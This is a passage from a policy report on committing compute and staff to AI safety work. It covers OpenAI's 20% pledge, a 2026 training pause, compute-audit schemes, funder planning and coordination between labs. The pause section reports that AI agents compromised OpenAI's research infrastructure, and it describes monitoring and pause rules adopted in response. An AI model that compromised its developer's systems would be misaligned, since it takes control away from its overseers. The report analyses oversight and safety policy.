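A group of US senators then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would keep the promise (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would continue to provide 20% for safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It also said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company.

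The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, because it did mention other teams. But it was about superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as additional. If that work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise without giving much extra compute to the problem the announcement was about. Without an agreed way to calculate the figure, outsiders couldn't determine whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

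The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew, because "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 2.5% of its compute by July 2026. A more useful promise would give the safety team a stated share of current compute each quarter and control over how to use it, so that anyone who wanted it back would have to ask the team.

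### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI moved compute much faster in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

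On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence about its cyber abilities. Over the next week, compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in this work, and that total compute in this work fell by only about 2%.

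Researchers had found other uses for the chips, and the restriction didn't require any of the chips to go to alignment. OpenAI doesn't break down the other work by purpose, so some of it may have been alignment. But a company that restricts a dangerous model can't assume the compute it frees will go to making models safer.

Safety had taken up a larger share of the work in the weeks before that. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to testing safety and security improvements that OpenAI needed before it could resume its normal work. OpenAI also prioritized safety and alignment projects when it moved work into the new environments. So compute can go to safety during a pause if a rule gives safety work priority, or if other work can't restart until the safety work is done.

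OpenAI has since adopted a rule for emergencies. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies who acts, how quickly, and what they do if they are unsure. A developer could also require that at least half of any compute a pause frees for more than a week go to alignment projects from a list that its safety team keeps ready. The one-half share is illustrative. Without a list, the compute would probably sit idle or return to capabilities research.

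### Committing AI labour in advance

Cotra pointed out to 80,000 Hours that developers have made no quantitative commitments on AI labour for safety, or even on human labour. Large companies find sudden changes difficult, so she would like them to raise the share of labour that goes to safety in steps as their models improve. A company that has already gone from 5% to 10% and then to 20% has a much smaller jump left to make in crunch time, when competitors will be pressing it hardest.

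Companies have begun to publish some figures on how they use compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of its compute allocation. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow development. Outsiders can use the figure as a baseline, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to any future allocation.

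ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes that AI companies commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on ECI, an index that combines many tests of AI ability. ptd bases the 25% on the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety, and concedes that the demand is weak beside other proposals. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and forecasters expect AI that outperforms top experts at about 210. A rise of five points used to go with one doubling in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, so a company that waited for 205 might have only one more doubling before AI outperformed top experts. The company could instead start earlier, for example with 10% when a model reached 175, and rise to 25% by 205. That would leave more time to find out whether it was keeping its word.

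A commitment should also specify where the compute comes from. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of capabilities research unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research slows development and delays the benefits to customers. Gan compares how much each option reduces the risk of catastrophe for the same loss to customers. In the main scenario, capabilities research is the better source if it uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. In one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The 64% threshold is not a precise rule, because it depends on the model's assumptions about delay and how much customers value the service, but it is a reason to consider capabilities research first.

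#### Checking how a company uses its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check such a commitment. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the purpose. It would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the result. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research, so a company couldn't reach its target by relabelling such work.

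Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large shift, such as their example of capabilities research falling from 66% of compute to 20%, but might not be enough to confirm that safety work had risen from 6% to 10%. Small early steps are therefore harder for outsiders to verify, even though they are easier for a company to take.

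### Paying for inference instead of salaries

Funders may also have to change what they buy. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. If AI becomes better than most grantees at their work, most of the money should go to inference, the computing that runs a trained model. Cotra suggests that funders record inference spending separately, check whether it is rising as fast as AI's abilities, and have grantees repeatedly test whether AI can do their work.

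The main obstacle may be the funder's procedures. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee typically found a grant and persuaded a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior, and so on through two to four layers. Cotra doubts that anyone would allow a billion dollars for automated research to be approved this way. AI might also become excellent at technical safety work while remaining poor at grantmaking. The funder's staff would then see little change in their own jobs and might not realise it was time to act.

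Existing grants also limit how fast a foundation can move money. As another illustration, suppose the foundation's 20 researchers have one-year grants, five of which end each quarter. If a trigger fires, the foundation can redirect only five salaries in the first quarter without ending grants early. Those salaries total $1.5 million a year, enough for about 68,000 agent-hours at the $22 an hour in the weak-to-strong study. To act sooner, the foundation could set aside, say, $2 million that two named employees can spend within a week of a trigger. It should still keep some money for people who check the agents' work.

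#### Whether outsiders could buy the best models

Cotra expects AI labour to be for sale at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies will probably be within about a month of each other and will need the revenue. But if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to open a large lead, that company could then withhold its best models or charge a very high price for them.

Renting chips might remain possible for longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, but their share could grow a lot within a few years. A funder would also need a model to run on the chips, and would have to either get a developer's permission to run that developer's best model or use one that anyone can download.

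Cotra suggests that a funder protect itself against high compute prices by owning chips, which it could rent out until it needs them, or shares in companies that make them. Suppose the foundation has set aside $3 million for compute and the price triples. If it held only cash, it could buy a third of what it planned. If it had put half the money in shares that also tripled, it would have $6 million and could buy two-thirds. But if the shares halved and the price of compute stayed the same, it could buy only three-quarters. The foundation would still need an access agreement, whether it held cash or shares.

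### What each decision-maker can do

The same trigger calls for different responses from different people, because they don't see the same evidence or control the same resources.

| Decision-maker | What it can see | What it can move | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Unreleased models, internal incidents and how fast research is speeding up | Its own staff, and the compute that company leaders give it | Experiments within days, but a lost share of compute only if leaders agree |
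| Funder | Grantees' results, released models and what companies publish | Reserves at once, and salaries as grants end | Unspent money, but not the closure of a research group |
| Government institute | Released models, and unreleased ones if companies or the law give it access | Staff and contracts, within public hiring and spending rules | Advice fairly easily, legal requirements slowly |
| Single researcher | Their own work, public results and what colleagues tell them | Their own time | A project within weeks, but a specialism only over months or years |

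A developer's safety team can act on the earliest evidence, so its triggers can be fast. But other people control its compute, as the Superalignment team found. The team should get the developer's leaders to agree in advance to give it a larger share when a trigger fires, and ask an executive or board member outside the research organisation to confirm that the compute arrives.

A funder sees less than a company's safety team and finds out later, so it should rely more on dates, reserves and contracts than on quick reactions to news from inside companies. Unlike a safety team, it can also support several independent groups that disagree about how soon AI help will arrive.

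A government institute may have the authority to inspect companies that wouldn't let a funder in. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification and guidelines for the risks of automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments require minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Cotra warned that regulators would struggle to decide what counts as safety research and don't yet have enough technical experts. When capabilities research speeds up, an institute that could supply those experts should probably move staff into verification before adding to its own alignment experiments. Early on, it should also settle its rules for using AI, since Cotra fears red tape will leave governments far behind the companies they oversee.

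A single researcher can specialise in one possible future, because splitting their time among all of them wouldn't be useful and other people in the field are covering other possibilities. They can also set a date to reconsider that choice with a colleague who disagrees with them. For example, a theorist could agree to spend two weeks each year trying to reproduce their latest result with AI agents, and to change projects if the agents succeed.

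### How reallocation goes wrong

#### People redefine the trigger

An organisation that reaches its trigger may decide that the trigger meant something else. According to Mengesha, companies resist fixed triggers because such triggers expose the trade-offs managers are making and limit their freedom to respond to competitors. False alarms from a badly chosen trigger also damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it.

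Mengesha proposes a registry of dated if-then plans, each listing the resources committed to it. An organisation could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and set the standards for auditing the plans.

The institute could do this on a small scale by giving its plan to another alignment group and promising to pay that group $200,000 if the institute doesn't follow it. The institute would still need a way to correct a bad trigger. It could allow changes only at fixed reviews, and none once the trigger is expected to fire within the lead time. If the measure broke during that period, the outside group would choose a replacement. A bond like this is much less likely to make an AI company act if the company expects to lose billions by slowing down. It also fails if only the company has the data showing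 whether it reached the trigger.

#### Staff can't change roles

Some of the people a plan reassigns may be unable to do the new work. If eight of the 20 people the institute moves in year 2 were only half as productive in their new roles, it would get 112 researcher-years and miss its goal of 120. To meet the goal with the same proportion struggling, it could start with at most 16 people on preparation.

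Twice a year, the institute could run a drill that moves four people between human research and preparing for automated research for two weeks, then ask their new colleagues what they managed to do. Two weeks isn't long enough to learn a field, but the drill would reveal missing software permissions, unwritten knowledge and people who don't want to move. The plan shouldn't count on moving those who can't. They might instead train others or finish the problem statements that a later AI would need.

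#### Everyone moves at once

If every group watches the same signposts, they may all respond the same way. In the institute's formula, 40 researcher-years of preparation lets AI reach half of its maximum output. If five identical institutes each did that much and shared the results, AI would reach 83% of the maximum. The last four would together add only 33 percentage points while giving up 160 researcher-years of human research. If only two did the preparation, AI would still reach 67%, and the other three would keep 120 researcher-years for human research. When all five move at once, they also compete for the same reviewers and compute.

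Mengesha warns that organisations planning alone may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. The registry's managers would compare the plans and point out overlaps before a crisis. The institutes could start without a public authority by exchanging their plans every six months. They could agree which of them would keep doing human research after a signal that AI help was close, and which would move first if the signal was strong.

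Developers have the opposite problem when they don't respond together. In August 2026, while OpenAI kept its largest run on hold, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The companies had not had the same incident, so their responses might reasonably differ. But a company has less reason to pause if it doesn't know what its rivals would do.

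Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. They wanted to cooperate, but when they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, cooperation collapsed because each expected too little from the others. AI developers don't know where their threshold lies either. If each published what it would do and what it expects from the others, that could reduce their uncertainty about one another, though not about the threshold.

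A binding agreement would be stronger but harder to reach. Cotra thinks a contract requiring each company to use half its compute for safety would probably run into serious antitrust problems unless the government allowed an exception. Mengesha argues that disclosure without a legal commitment could still improve coordination considerably. Nobody has tested the registry for AI. The International Health Regulations are a partial precedent, since they require countries to report certain threats within a set time, before anyone knows how serious they are. Developers could begin with a similar rule, under which any developer that pauses training for safety reasons would tell the others within a day what it has stopped and what evidence would let it restart.
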